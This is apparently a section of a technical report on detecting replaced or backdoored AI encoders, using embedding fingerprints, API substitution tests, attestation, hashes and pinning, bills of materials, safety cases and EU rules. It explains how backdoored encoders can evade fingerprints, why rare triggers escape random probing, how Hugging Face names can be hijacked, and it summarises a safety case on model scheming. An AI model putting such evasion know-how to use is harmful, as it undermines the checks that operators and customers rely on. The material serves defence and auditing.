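A builder may have a simpler question, such as whether a supplier has delivered the type of encoder it advertised. A tester can investigate this by comparing how two encoders arrange the same images. One suitable measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let each row of X contain one encoder's vector for an image, and each row of Y the other encoder's vector for the same image, with the average of each column subtracted. Then

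CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA runs from 0 to 1 and stays the same if either encoder's vectors rotate. It is high when the two encoders agree about which images are alike.

Encoders with longer vectors can get a high CKA by chance. To correct for this, Radwan (2026), in *The Shared Substrate of Modern Encoders*, shuffled the images so that the rows no longer matched and recalculated the score 200 times. The corrected score is

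(observed CKA - τ) / (1 - τ)

or zero if this is negative, where τ is the value that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. If the observed CKA is 0.70 and τ is 0.25, the corrected score is 0.60.

Radwan used this score as a fingerprint and separated related from unrelated vision encoders with an AUC (also called AUROC) of 0.92. This means a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair about 92% of the time, so one comparison is useful evidence but not proof. The median scores were fairly close, at 0.669 for related pairs and 0.547 for unrelated ones.

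The fingerprint still achieved an AUC of 0.916 with only 200 images. It needs only embeddings, so a customer could use it on a service that returns them but keeps its weights private.

A matching fingerprint can identify an encoder's family but does not prove that the copy is unmodified, because the fingerprint survives many modifications. In Radwan's tests, copies with weights rounded to 8 bits scored 0.97 to 0.99 against their originals. This robustness helps in tracing copied models but makes the fingerprint a weak test for tampering. Attackers also try to keep the embeddings of ordinary pictures close to the originals, so a fingerprint taken from ordinary pictures could match even if pictures containing the trigger produced completely different embeddings.

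The score fell steadily as Radwan made larger changes to an encoder's vectors. A tester who has the original encoder could use the score to measure general drift. However, the changes were rounding, pruning and simulated fine-tuning, which, unlike a carefully hidden backdoor, also affect how the encoder handles ordinary pictures.

The fingerprint also often fails to identify the exact encoder a modified model came from. Radwan made eight modified models by changing the weights of known encoders, and the method identified the correct original for only four. It matched some copies of EfficientNet-B0, a small encoder, to a different design, MobileNetV3.

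### Testing a system through its answers

A customer who can't see the weights or embeddings has to rely on the system's output. Researchers have developed statistical tests for a similar problem, in which a company sells access to one language model through an API (an interface for other software) but secretly substitutes a cheaper one.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that subtle changes were hard to detect from text alone. Classifiers trained to distinguish the answers of several language models from those of copies with 8-bit weights were right only about half the time, no better than guessing. Exact comparison also failed, because answers from API services did not exactly match those from a local copy of the same model, even with random sampling switched off. Differences in hardware and software were the probable cause.

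They also tested a method that compares the overall distribution of answers from two models. When the company used the altered model for only 20% of requests, the test raised an alarm about 5% of the time. It was designed to raise false alarms at that same rate, so it was useless in this case. Log probabilities, the scores a model gives to each possible next token, provide stronger evidence, but a company can withhold them, and the tester needs a copy of the advertised model for comparison.

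*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses questions about obscure facts. Most models agree on well-known facts, and a model may answer inconsistently about very obscure ones. On some questions between these extremes, one model keeps giving the same answer, sometimes a wrong one, while other models often answer differently. The tester collects such questions from the official service, then counts how many of the suspect service's answers differ.

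The official service also sometimes gives different answers to the same question, so the test must allow for this. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Fang and colleagues found a disagreement rate of 1.3% on 224 questions, or about 3 answers. They use a cautious upper estimate of the true rate, about 4.4%. If a suspect service answered all 224 questions, the test would flag it at 16 or more differences, because a genuine service with a 4.4% rate would produce that many less than 5% of the time.

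KBF caught all 155 substitutions in the main experiment, each with a model that was cheaper or in the same price range. It raised no false alarms in 16 tests of honest services. That is too few tests to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 17%, but another 28 tests, on a larger group that included newer models, also produced no false alarms. KBF remained accurate when Fang and colleagues added different instructions or retrieved documents, or made the answers more random.

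The evidence is weaker when a service replaces only some answers. In simulations with two rounds of questions, KBF reached a 95% detection rate once a budget substitute handled 15% to 34% of requests, or once a substitute in the same class handled 22% to 55%.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test for this partial substitution. The tester runs a local copy of the advertised model and measures how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. The score is

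z = (total surprisal - expected surprisal) / √variance

where a token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability. If an answer's total surprisal is 12 above expectation and the variance is 9, z is 4. The test counts answers with z above 3.

An honest company can also make answers more surprising, for example by raising the temperature, a setting that controls randomness. Mei and colleagues therefore choose the temperature that brings the batch's scores closest to zero on average. This removes much of the shift caused by settings an honest company might use, while individual answers from another model still stand out. Mei and colleagues set the alarm threshold using 16 to 19 such configurations, including different penalties for repeating words.

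The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each of the 26 honest services tested. The table gives detection rates for a service that advertises Qwen3.8-27B, using 200 requests with answers of up to 400 tokens.

| Substitute | 5% of answers replaced | 10% replaced | 25% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
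| Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The test could hardly detect the previous version of the same model when it came from the developer's own platform. In 79% to 99% of audits, it flagged a service that adds its own hidden instructions, even though that service may well have been running the advertised model. An alarm therefore shows that the answers are unusual in some way, but a tester needs other evidence to identify the cause.

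### Whether output tests would detect a changed encoder

These tests would miss a replaced vision encoder if the language model stayed the same. Their questions contain no images, so the vision encoder doesn't affect the answers. A vision-language model could pass KBF while running Liu and Zhang's altered encoder.

A tester could adapt KBF by sending images. Before deployment, the builder would record the system's answers to questions about small details, such as the number of objects or the wording of a sign, and keep only the answers that stay the same over repeated runs. Later, the tester would ask the same questions and count the answers that differ. This would detect a change somewhere in the system, but the cause might be the language model or the image settings rather than the encoder.

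The images would need careful selection, because a language model may ignore changes in what its encoder supplies. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026), a study of six vision-language models, reports that on some images, a simple classifier could tell altered images from the originals using the encoder's output, yet the language model's most likely next token changed for only 2% to 11% of them. The same language models did respond to changes in other images. The study altered images rather than encoders, so it provides only indirect evidence about replacing an encoder.

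For document search, comparing a system's answers with stored ones is a more promising test, since Zhou and colleagues changed many of a system's answers just by rounding its query encoder. However, a commercial service would also produce some differences for harmless reasons.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether someone can detect a replaced encoder from the larger system's outputs alone. A useful experiment would replace only the encoder and compare the detection rate with the false-alarm rate after harmless updates. It would also need to include image generators, since KBF and API-TAIL both require written answers.

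### How many random probes a tester needs

Some changes affect so few inputs that even a perfect comparison would usually miss them. If a change appears on a share p of inputs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n random probes is

1 - (1 - p)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of detecting a change that appears on a fraction p of inputs, a tester needs n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 - p) independent random probes, which is roughly 3/p when p is small. If the change appears on 1 input in 1,000, the tester needs 2,995 probes. With 1,000 probes, the chance of detecting it is 63%.

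This assumes that the tester recognises the change whenever it appears. If the tester notices it only half the time, the number of probes doubles to about 6,000. Ordinary variation in the answers raises the number further, because one unusual answer is no longer convincing evidence of a change.

Choosing the inputs can greatly reduce the number of probes a test needs. Suppose a backdoor damages 1 in 10 prompts about a particular style, but only 1 in 100,000 prompts overall. A random test would need about 300,000 probes, while a test of that style would need 29. Testing 100 possible styles would take 2,900 probes, which would be enough if the right style was among them.

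Such calculations don't help with a secret trigger that never occurs in the tester's inputs, because p is then zero and the chance of finding the trigger stays at zero however many probes the tester sends. Guessing is impractical for all but the simplest triggers. A sequence of eight lower-case letters has about 209 billion possibilities, which would take more than six years to try at 1,000 per second, and faint noise across an image has far more. Access to the weights helps because a scanner can use the encoder's own calculations to search for a trigger instead of waiting to encounter one by chance.

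### Hardware attestation

Customers can verify an encoder with much less guesswork if the provider runs it in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a processor that protects programs and data from the rest of the machine. The processor calculates a digest, a short code that depends on every bit of the software and weights loaded there, and signs it with a key built into the chip. The customer checks the signature and compares the digest with the expected one. If anyone changes even one weight before the encoder is loaded, the digests won't match.

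Cai and colleagues measured how much the protection slowed an 8-billion-parameter Llama model running on an Nvidia H100 processor. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protected system produced 943 tokens per second, compared with 971 without protection, a drop of about 3%. With one request at a time, it was 15% slower. The speed is acceptable for many services, but providers have to install suitable hardware and choose to offer the check.

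A valid attestation is strong evidence that the listed software and weights were loaded on genuine hardware. It protects even against a provider who replaces only a few answers, as long as the customer can verify that every answer comes from the attested machine. Customers then have to trust the chip manufacturer and the security of the hardware instead of the provider's description of the model.

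Attestation cannot establish that the weights are safe. If a builder downloads a backdoored encoder and publishes its digest, the encoder will pass every check. The digest also covers only the files the provider includes. A provider could attest the language model and leave out the vision encoder, the tokenizer or the setting that selects an encoder layer. For a complete check, the customer needs a list of every component and a digest for each from a source the provider does not control.

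## Model cards, bills of materials and other provenance records

A customer who wants to know which models a system contains usually starts with the documents its makers published. The main document for a single model is often a model card, which describes the model's intended uses, tests and limits.

### CLIP's model card

OpenAI's *Model Card* for CLIP lists "any deployed use case of the model" as out of scope, whether commercial or not. Each use needs its own tests because CLIP's performance varies with the set of categories it has to choose from. OpenAI advises against even image search in a restricted setting without thorough testing on a fixed set of categories. It also rules out surveillance and face recognition, however well the model performs, and recommends using CLIP only in English.

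Builders deployed CLIP anyway. The card covers CLIP-L, whose text encoder is part of Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3. In August 2026, Hugging Face showed 6.4 million downloads of this version in the previous month. There are probably far fewer users than downloads, since one server may download the same model many times, but the figure is still hard to explain by research alone.

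CLIP's model card offers limited help to builders who use its text encoder inside an image generator. OpenAI lists 33 datasets on which it tested CLIP, for tasks such as recognising objects, actions and printed text. None of these tests covers that use, which is unsurprising for a model from January 2021. Some of the card's warnings are still relevant. For example, OpenAI notes that CLIP struggles to count objects, but a builder would have to find out how this affects generated pictures.

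### How developers document models on Hugging Face

Many models have no card. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covers 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, of which 67% had a card, and half of those cards were shorter than about 240 words. As developers fine-tuned one another's models, the cards tended to get shorter and rely more on templates and automatically generated text. Someone who downloads a modified encoder may therefore never see the limits the original developer listed.

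Developers can also fill in structured fields that software can read. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues collected these fields for 1.92 million models in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026). They found that developers had named a base model, the model they started from, for 29.6% of the models and a training dataset for 7.1%.

The first figure includes models trained from scratch, which have no base model to name, so it is not the share of modified models with a documented origin. The second figure is harder to excuse because almost every model learned from some data, although a copy with rounded weights may involve no new data.

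Some developers put the information in the card's text instead of the structured fields. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (Podstawski, 2026) reports that a simple program that read the cards of modified models identified their base models nearly as well as the best method that used a network of recorded links.

Information can also disappear when a developer builds a model into a product. Jewitt and colleagues examined 2,104 links between applications and models that came with a complete licence and copyright notice. The application had kept the notice in only 121 of these links (5.75%). All the applications still named the model in their code, which is how the researchers found them, but a customer who receives only the finished product may not see that code.

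Sometimes the information is missing from the start. The text encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which 907 applications in the study used, had an open-source licence label but not the full licence text, so the developers of those applications could not have copied the text from the encoder's files.

In *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem partly to different habits. They surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who use such models in their own software. Only 22% of the publishers said they fully documented more than 80% of their models, and about two-thirds said time pressure often or always got in the way.

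Publishers and users also differed significantly on where they expected to find 16 of 20 kinds of information. For training settings, 67.5% of publishers used the README file, while 42% of users looked for a separate configuration file. Some of the disagreement may be only about names, because the README on Hugging Face is the model card. For test results, 65% of publishers used the README and 38% of users looked in the model card.

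To verify a base model's origin, 60% of publishers and 40% of users relied on the site's tags and cards, while only 24% of publishers and 15% of users inspected the weights or audited the model manually. An undocumented encoder inside an image generator is a hidden upstream model, but only 6% of users listed hidden upstream models among their three main worries. About 7% of invited publishers and 5% of invited users took part, so the answers may not represent everyone who shares or uses models.

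### Hashes, pinned versions and signatures

A builder can check whether an encoder matches its record by computing a hash of the file. SHA-256, a common method, always produces 64 characters. Capitalizing the first letter of "hello" changes the start of its hash from 2cf24dba to 185f8db3.

If the installed file has the recorded hash, it is for practical purposes the same file. A mismatch shows that the file is different, but not whether somebody planted a backdoor or merely saved the same weights in another format.

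A hash also doesn't establish who made a file. If a publisher lists the hash next to the encoder, an intruder who takes over the publisher's account can replace both. A cryptographic signature makes this harder. The publisher uses a secret key to compute the signature from the file's hash, and anyone can check it with a matching public key. A valid signature proves that someone with the secret key approved this exact file. Users still have to know which public key belongs to the publisher, because an impostor can use a different key to put a valid signature on a backdoored encoder.

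Pinning controls which version of a model the software loads. Hugging Face stores each model in a repository, where every saved version, called a commit, has its own identifier. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) explains that code that gives only the account and model name fetches the latest version. If the developer adds the identifier of the commit they tested, the code fetches that version instead.

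Suppose a shop's search engine loads its encoder by name, and the encoder's publisher uploads an improved version under the same name. Servers that are already running keep the old encoder in memory, but a server that starts after the upload loads the new one and compares new query vectors with the old encoder's document vectors. A customer's results then depend on which server answers, even though nobody at the shop has changed anything.

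Pinning a commit also fixes the versions of the tokenizer and settings files stored with the weights, which a hash of the weight file alone would not cover. Pinning does not cover choices in the builder's own code, such as which encoder layer supplies the vectors.

### Reused and imitated account names

Loading a model by name is more dangerous if someone else can take over the name. Saraf and Balassiano found that when an organisation deleted its Hugging Face account, anyone could register the same account name, upload a different model under the old model name and wait for other people's software to fetch it.

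If the organisation deletes its account, software that downloads the model stops working until someone takes the name, which might alert users. If the organisation first transfers the model to another account, users get no such warning, because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one and the software keeps working. If an attacker later registers the old name, the redirection stops and the same requests fetch the attacker's model.

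Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which let customers deploy models from Hugging Face. On each service they found models whose original accounts no longer existed, registered one of the account names and uploaded a model containing hidden code. When they deployed the model, the code gave them access to the computing environment running it. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models whose account names anyone could register.

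Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google began daily scans that block the deployment of models whose accounts have disappeared. In September 2025, they wrote that the general risk remained.

Their demonstration used code that took control of a machine, but an attacker could instead upload a working encoder with a backdoor. The backdoor might go unnoticed for longer, because the system would still give sensible answers to ordinary inputs. Pinning should prevent the substitution, since the attacker's new repository would not contain the old commit and the download would fail. Saraf and Balassiano also recommend keeping a checked copy in storage that the builder controls, so that the system keeps running if the original disappears.

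Pinning does not protect a user who chooses the wrong account. Expert Insights' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repository Racked Up 244,000 Downloads* (2026) reports that an account called Open-OSS imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter project and reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list in under 18 hours. Researchers at the security company HiddenLayer identified the fake on 7 May 2026, and Hugging Face removed it. According to Fadilpašić's *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face*, the files installed a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

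Impostors can also trick a company's staff into handing over models. *Organization Confusion on Hugging Face* describes a researcher who registered an account under a company's name. Employees thought the account was official, joined it and uploaded private models. As the account's owner, the researcher could read and change all of them. An attacker in that position could have altered an encoder before the company downloaded it again.

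### AI bills of materials

A product can contain many models, each with its own card, hash and history. A bill of materials collects this information in a list that software can read. Software companies already use such lists to find products that contain a faulty component. An AI bill of materials adds models and datasets to the list.

In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, which brings together the cybersecurity agencies of seven large economies, published a list of 50 fields for such a record, grouped into seven clusters.

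| Cluster | Number of fields | What the fields could record about an encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who wrote the record and when, with a signature |
| System level properties | 9 | That the system contains the encoder, and where its vectors go |
| Models | 13 | Its name, version, producer, base model, training and hash |
| Dataset properties | 10 | The data used to train or fine-tune it |
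| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware that run it |
| Security properties | 4 | Protective measures and known weaknesses |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Robustness scores, and figures such as speed and uptime |

The signature in the first cluster covers the record, not the model files, but it still helps protect the encoder because the record contains the encoder's hash. If someone replaces the encoder, its hash no longer matches the recorded one, and if they also edit the recorded hash, the signature is no longer valid.

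The G7 guidance calls these fields "minimum elements" but states that they are not mandatory and create no requirements, standards or legislation. Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, argue that a voluntary list can hardly serve as a minimum. Friedman led the US cybersecurity agency CISA's work on software bills of materials until July 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*.

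Friedman and Leiserson also object that some fields are too open-ended for different companies to fill in consistently. They propose starting with a shorter list that includes a model's name, version, hash, supplier and original developer, and the models it was derived from. The shorter list would be easier to adopt and would cover most replacements of an encoder's weights.

One field they criticise is "model input-output properties", where a builder would record the tokenizer and how the system prepares images. A shorter list without this field would not show changes to either, and neither does a hash of the weight file.

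### A sample entry

The following invented record describes an image generator with three text encoders. The generator's developer, Example Studio, fine-tuned one of the encoders to suppress violent content. The field names come from the G7 guidance, and the hashes and commit identifier are shortened.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System name and version | PictureMaker 3.2 |
| System components | Text encoders: CLIP-L (modified), CLIP-G, T5-XXL; denoiser; image decoder; image filter |
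| System data flow | Prompt to all three text encoders; their vectors to the denoiser; second-to-last layer used for both CLIP encoders |
| Model name and version | CLIP-L Reduced Violence 1.1 |
| Model identifier | example-studio/clip-l-reduced-violence, commit 4e1b…c7 |
| Model timestamp | 14 September 2026 |
| Model producer | OpenAI (original training); Example Studio (fine-tuning) |
| Model description | Fine-tuned from OpenAI's CLIP-L, file hash a41f…06; tested only in PictureMaker 3.2; may weaken prompts about surgery |
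| Model hash value and algorithm | 7c0e…d9, SHA-256 |
| Model input-output properties | English text, up to 77 tokens, original CLIP tokenizer; vectors of 768 numbers |
| Model training properties | Low-rank adapter of rank 16, merged into the weights |
| Dataset name and hash | Violence Caption Pairs 2, e350…1b |
| SBOM author and signature | Example Studio, signed 15 September 2026 |

The other two encoders, the denoiser, the decoder and the filter would each need an entry of their own.

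The guidance calls for the model a developer started from but doesn't specifically call for its hash. Example Studio's record includes the hash because "CLIP-L" could refer to any copy in circulation. With the hash, a tester can find the exact original and compare its weights with the modified ones.

The base model's hash also matters if someone later discovers a backdoor in the copy that Example Studio started from. The modified encoder could well be unsafe too, because a backdoor can survive fine-tuning. Fine-tuning gave the encoder a new hash, so a search of installed files for a41f…06 would miss it, but a search of the model descriptions for that hash would find it.

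This kind of search fails if any developer in the chain doesn't record the previous model. One family of IBM models that Laufer and colleagues mapped spans five generations, so its longest chain has four links. If each developer independently records the previous model 70% of the time, the whole chain will be recorded about 24% of the time (0.7⁴).

### Formats and adoption

Two existing formats can hold such a record. SPDX, which the Linux Foundation maintains, gained fields for AI models and datasets in version 3.0. CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP, can include a model card, training settings and the origin of the data. A builder could use either to store a hash for each of PictureMaker's encoders.

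Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues (2025) argue in *TAIBOM* that neither format ties a model securely to the data and code that produced it. Example Studio could list the correct hashes of its encoder and a harmless dataset even if it had trained the encoder on something else. Their alternative, also called TAIBOM, signs each component and links the signed components. This would reveal later tampering, but a dishonest developer could still sign a false statement, and the paper warns that "trusted" does not mean "secure".

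A record can also be wrong by accident and still pass a format check. Podstawski found this in HuggingBench, a collection of data about Hugging Face models. Each set of files passed 34 checks, such as whether every identifier was unique and within the permitted range. But in three of the four sets describing the models, different files used different numbers for the same model, so software that relied on the numbers attached facts to the wrong models. Matching the entries by name revealed the error in seconds. Someone could also enter CLIP-G's hash under CLIP-L in a valid bill of materials. To catch that, a builder has to hash the file the system loads.

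Software can fill in many of the fields automatically. *AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues, 2026) describes such tools as scarce and presents one that produces SPDX records. The tool copies settings and test results from a developer's training software, and uses a language model to write descriptions from code and documentation. The researchers tested it on eight small projects and rated 59% of the 124 fields perfect and 32% good. The copied fields were reliable, but the language model sometimes invented details. It also had trouble describing models' limitations, which often requires knowledge that isn't in the files.

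Automatic tools can also produce different lists for the same software, according to research cited in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026). The paper's system, an extension of CycloneDX, records the model before loading, while it runs and afterwards. This could reveal an encoder that someone replaced after the developer finished the original bill of materials.

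Adoption of AI bills of materials is at an early stage. Friedman and Leiserson report that several companies sell tools for making them and that more than one major contractor claims to use them internally. But they call practical implementation "nascent", and Ajibode and colleagues find no large-scale adoption. One obstacle is that customers don't know what to ask for and suppliers don't know what to provide. Friedman and Leiserson therefore want industry and government to agree on a basic list, and purchasers to set a timetable for requiring it.

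Requirements for ordinary software may bring some of this information into AI products sooner. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which CISA and partner agencies published in July 2026, adds a hash for each component and a signature for the record. It covers AI software but leaves AI-specific fields to other guidance, and it too creates no new requirements. It also notes that the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to provide a software bill of materials.

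### Identity and behaviour

An accurate bill of materials identifies an encoder but does not establish how it will behave in a new system. Zhou and colleagues tested a compressed encoder that disrupted a search engine far more than a classifier, although the bills of materials for both systems could have listed it with the same name, base model and hash.

The G7 performance fields would not reveal the difference, because they cover security measures such as robustness and operational figures such as speed and uptime, but not how often a replacement changes the system's answers. A builder could add a link to test results, but results from the classifier would be a poor guide to the search engine. Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge that a bill of materials can show what went into a system but can't fully capture its behaviour at a given moment, especially if the system retrieves outside data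 or uses other tools.

The record still helps customers decide when to test. If the records for PictureMaker 3.2 and 3.3 list the same denoiser but different hashes for CLIP-L, a customer who compares them knows that the old test results may no longer apply. The next step is to run behavioural tests on the whole generator with the new encoder. Without these records, a customer might never learn that the encoder had changed.

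## How system-level audits treat a replaced component

A customer who learns from a bill of materials that an encoder has changed still has to decide which safety tests to repeat, and that depends on what the earlier tests examined. Auditors can test a model on its own, judge a finished product's outputs, or study how the product's components affect one another. For an image generator, they could run a benchmark on the text encoder, send prompts to the complete generator, or change only the encoder and measure the effect on the pictures and the filter.

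### What current audits leave out

Neumann and Singh (2026) argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that auditors routinely test models and finished products but rarely study the interactions between components. Their evidence is a brief survey of published audits of language-model systems. Most audits of models use benchmarks to measure abilities such as answering questions or resisting attacks. Some researchers examine a single component, such as a safety filter or a compression method, but usually outside the product that will contain it. Audits of products rely on user studies, simulated tasks and compliance checks, and mostly treat the model inside as a black box.

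Neumann and Singh use the word "cascade" for effects that build up as one component's output becomes another's input. In their example, an employee tells a company's mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the situation as a crisis, and a language model writes a response to a crisis. The company ends up with a formal report about what may have been a moment of stress, even though every component could have passed its own tests.

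The effects of replacing a component are hard to audit because different organisations control a system's components, and each usually sees only its own. AI agents make this harder by choosing tools as they work, so two requests to the same product may involve different components.

Neumann and Singh report no experiments, so they can't say how often audits miss a serious problem. Their examples of components include retrieval systems and safety filters, which often contain encoders, but not encoders themselves. Shire and Kim's experiments with filters provide some of the missing evidence. After one Mistral update, a filter caught half as many harmful prompts as before, and an auditor who tested only the new language model would have missed this.

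### Whether a test of the whole system is enough

One could reply that harm has to reach people through a system's outputs or actions, so a test of the whole system will capture any effect of a new encoder that matters to users. Neumann and Singh accept that product audits detect some cascades, but they object that auditors often can't identify the cause and may miss behaviour that nobody thought to test.

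The repair depends on the cause of the failure. A filter that misses harmful prompts after an encoder update may need only a new threshold, or it may need a different encoder. The two faults could look identical to someone who sees only which prompts get through.

Missed behaviour is a bigger problem for the reply, which would be correct if auditors could test every input. In practice they test a small sample, and they need to know about the components to choose the inputs well. Chen and Zhu, for example, found the damage to black-and-white pictures because they knew which style to examine.

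A safeguard that works can also hide a component that has become worse. Suppose an image generator draws violent pictures for 2% of a set of risky prompts and its filter misses 5% of those pictures, so 0.1% of the prompts result in a violent picture reaching the user. A new text encoder then raises the generator's rate to 20%, which raises the share reaching the user to 1%. A test of the finished product with 100 prompts would still find no violent pictures about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). With the filter off, the same prompts would produce about 20.

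Auditors need some measurements from inside the system as well as tests of what users receive. A good way to get both for a replaced encoder is to keep everything else fixed, run the old and new encoders on the same inputs, and compare the embeddings, the filter's decisions and the final outputs.

### Safety cases and when to reopen them

Developers in aviation, rail and nuclear power have long used safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. A developer might claim that an image generator rarely draws violence, offer a test of 1,000 prompts as evidence, and argue that these prompts resemble what users will type. If the developer then replaces the text encoder,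 the claim may still be true, but the test results come from the system with the old encoder.

AI companies have started to publish safety cases. In one from 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. DeepMind said a model would need both exceptional stealth and awareness of its own situation to do this, and that tests suggested Gemini lacked them.

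*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six outside reviewers spent about four person-months examining this argument. They could not tell whether DeepMind's claim covered only the model's weights or also the software that gives the model tools and memory. DeepMind had not explained what would happen to the safety case after a model update. It expected the argument to hold for the model's immediate successors over the next four months, but the reviewers objected that this limit was informal and not tied to anything measurable.

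The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro contains a similar rule. According to Barrett and colleagues, if a model stays below the alert level for a dangerous capability, Google assumes that models developed before the next regular test will too. Under a rule like this, a company could introduce a new component between tests and assume, without checking, that the system is still below the alert level.

Barrett and colleagues recommend that every safety case list the events that should reopen it. Their examples are model updates, sudden gains in capability, wider deployment and new information about threats. They also want developers to state the conditions under which the safety case no longer applies and to keep collecting data while the system is in use.

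A replaced encoder would reopen such a safety case only if the developer counted it as a model update. The reviewers' own description of an AI system lists 11 components, including a language model, a memory store, a tool gateway and safety monitors, but does not list encoders separately. A vision encoder would presumably belong to the language model, but an encoder that searches stored memories would be part of the memory store, and one inside a content filter would be part of the safety monitors. An engineer could replace either of the last two without considering it a model update.

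The review is a limited guide to industry practice because it covers only one safety case and the reviewers could not establish whether DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment or had published it only as research. They applied the stricter standard for a deployment decision and attribute the gaps they found to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind in particular.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues propose a reusable argument for systems that keep changing. Its main claim is that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". To support it, the developer has to show that

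- the update followed a formal procedure, with a way to go back to the old version;
- the new version did not do significantly worse than the old one on safety tests;
- measurements of the running system stay within limits set in advance;
- somebody reviewed and approved the updated safety case.

This argument could cover a replaced encoder, although the researchers' examples are model updates, retraining, new data, new tools and changes to the surrounding software. They also note that many applications depend on models that another company can update without notice. A builder who gets embeddings from an outside service might therefore not know that "update U" has happened.

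The requirement to do no significantly worse is too weak if it means only that a statistical test found no significant difference. Suppose the old encoder leads to 6 unsafe pictures from 300 prompts and the new one leads to 12. The unsafe rate has doubled from 2% to 4%, but a standard test gives p = 0.15, well above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. With so few prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 0.7 percentage points to a rise of 4.7, so a dangerous update could pass.

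A safer rule is to choose the largest acceptable increase beforehand and approve the update only if the whole confidence interval lies below it. With a limit of one percentage point, the new encoder would fail. Lee, Zhu and colleagues recommend this kind of rule elsewhere in the paper, for comparing an AI system with the human process it replaces.

A developer could specify that the safety case applies only while the hashes of every encoder and tokenizer, the choice of encoder layer, and the filter thresholds match a signed list. If any of these changed, the developer would have to reassess the claims that depend on it.

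### EU rules on modified systems

Under the European Union's AI Act, some changes to a system require a new assessment. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, explains that this applies to high-risk systems, which include certain tools for recruitment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as well as some AI in regulated products. A provider must complete a conformity assessment before selling such a system, to check that it meets the Act's requirements, such as those for accuracy, robustness and human oversight.

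A later change counts as a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The modified system then needs a new conformity assessment. If a customer or another company makes the change, that organisation becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

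Many of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendment, the regulation delayed the high-risk duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for the uses listed in the Act, and by 12 months, to 2 August 2028, for regulated products.

Schnurr gives an example similar to replacing an encoder. The vendor of a tool that screens job applications replaces the general-purpose model inside it with a newer version, which significantly changes the tool's accuracy. Whether this is a substantial modification depends on whether the original assessment anticipated such an update. The next table applies the same reasoning to encoders, which Schnurr does not discuss by name. The results in the table are probable, because the European Commission was still preparing guidelines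 on substantial modification in June 2026.

| Change | Probable result |
|---|---|
| A vendor makes an unplanned encoder replacement in a tool that ranks job applicants, and the tool no longer meets the accuracy requirements | Substantial modification, so the vendor needs a new assessment |
| The vendor replaces the encoder as planned in the original assessment, and the results stay within its limits | No new assessment |
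| The vendor rounds the encoder's weights, and tests confirm that the tool still meets every requirement | Probably ordinary maintenance |
| An employer installs its own encoder, and the tool no longer meets the accuracy requirements | The employer becomes the provider and needs a new assessment |
| A company turns a general document search engine into a tool for ranking applicants | The new purpose makes the system high-risk, even with the same encoder |
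| A company replaces the encoder in an ordinary image generator | No new assessment, because the generator is not high-risk |

The rounded encoder is a difficult case because rounding can change many of a system's answers while hardly changing its accuracy, as Zhou and colleagues found. In a recruitment tool, a similar change could alter who gets an interview while leaving the average accuracy within its limit. Whether that affects compliance depends on how the provider originally measured accuracy and fairness.

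Even a substantial modification does not always require repeating every test. Schnurr cites the Blue Guide, the Commission's general guidance on product rules, which lets manufacturers keep test results for aspects that a modification does not affect. But an encoder feeds every downstream part, so a provider that replaces one would need a reason to treat any result as unaffected.

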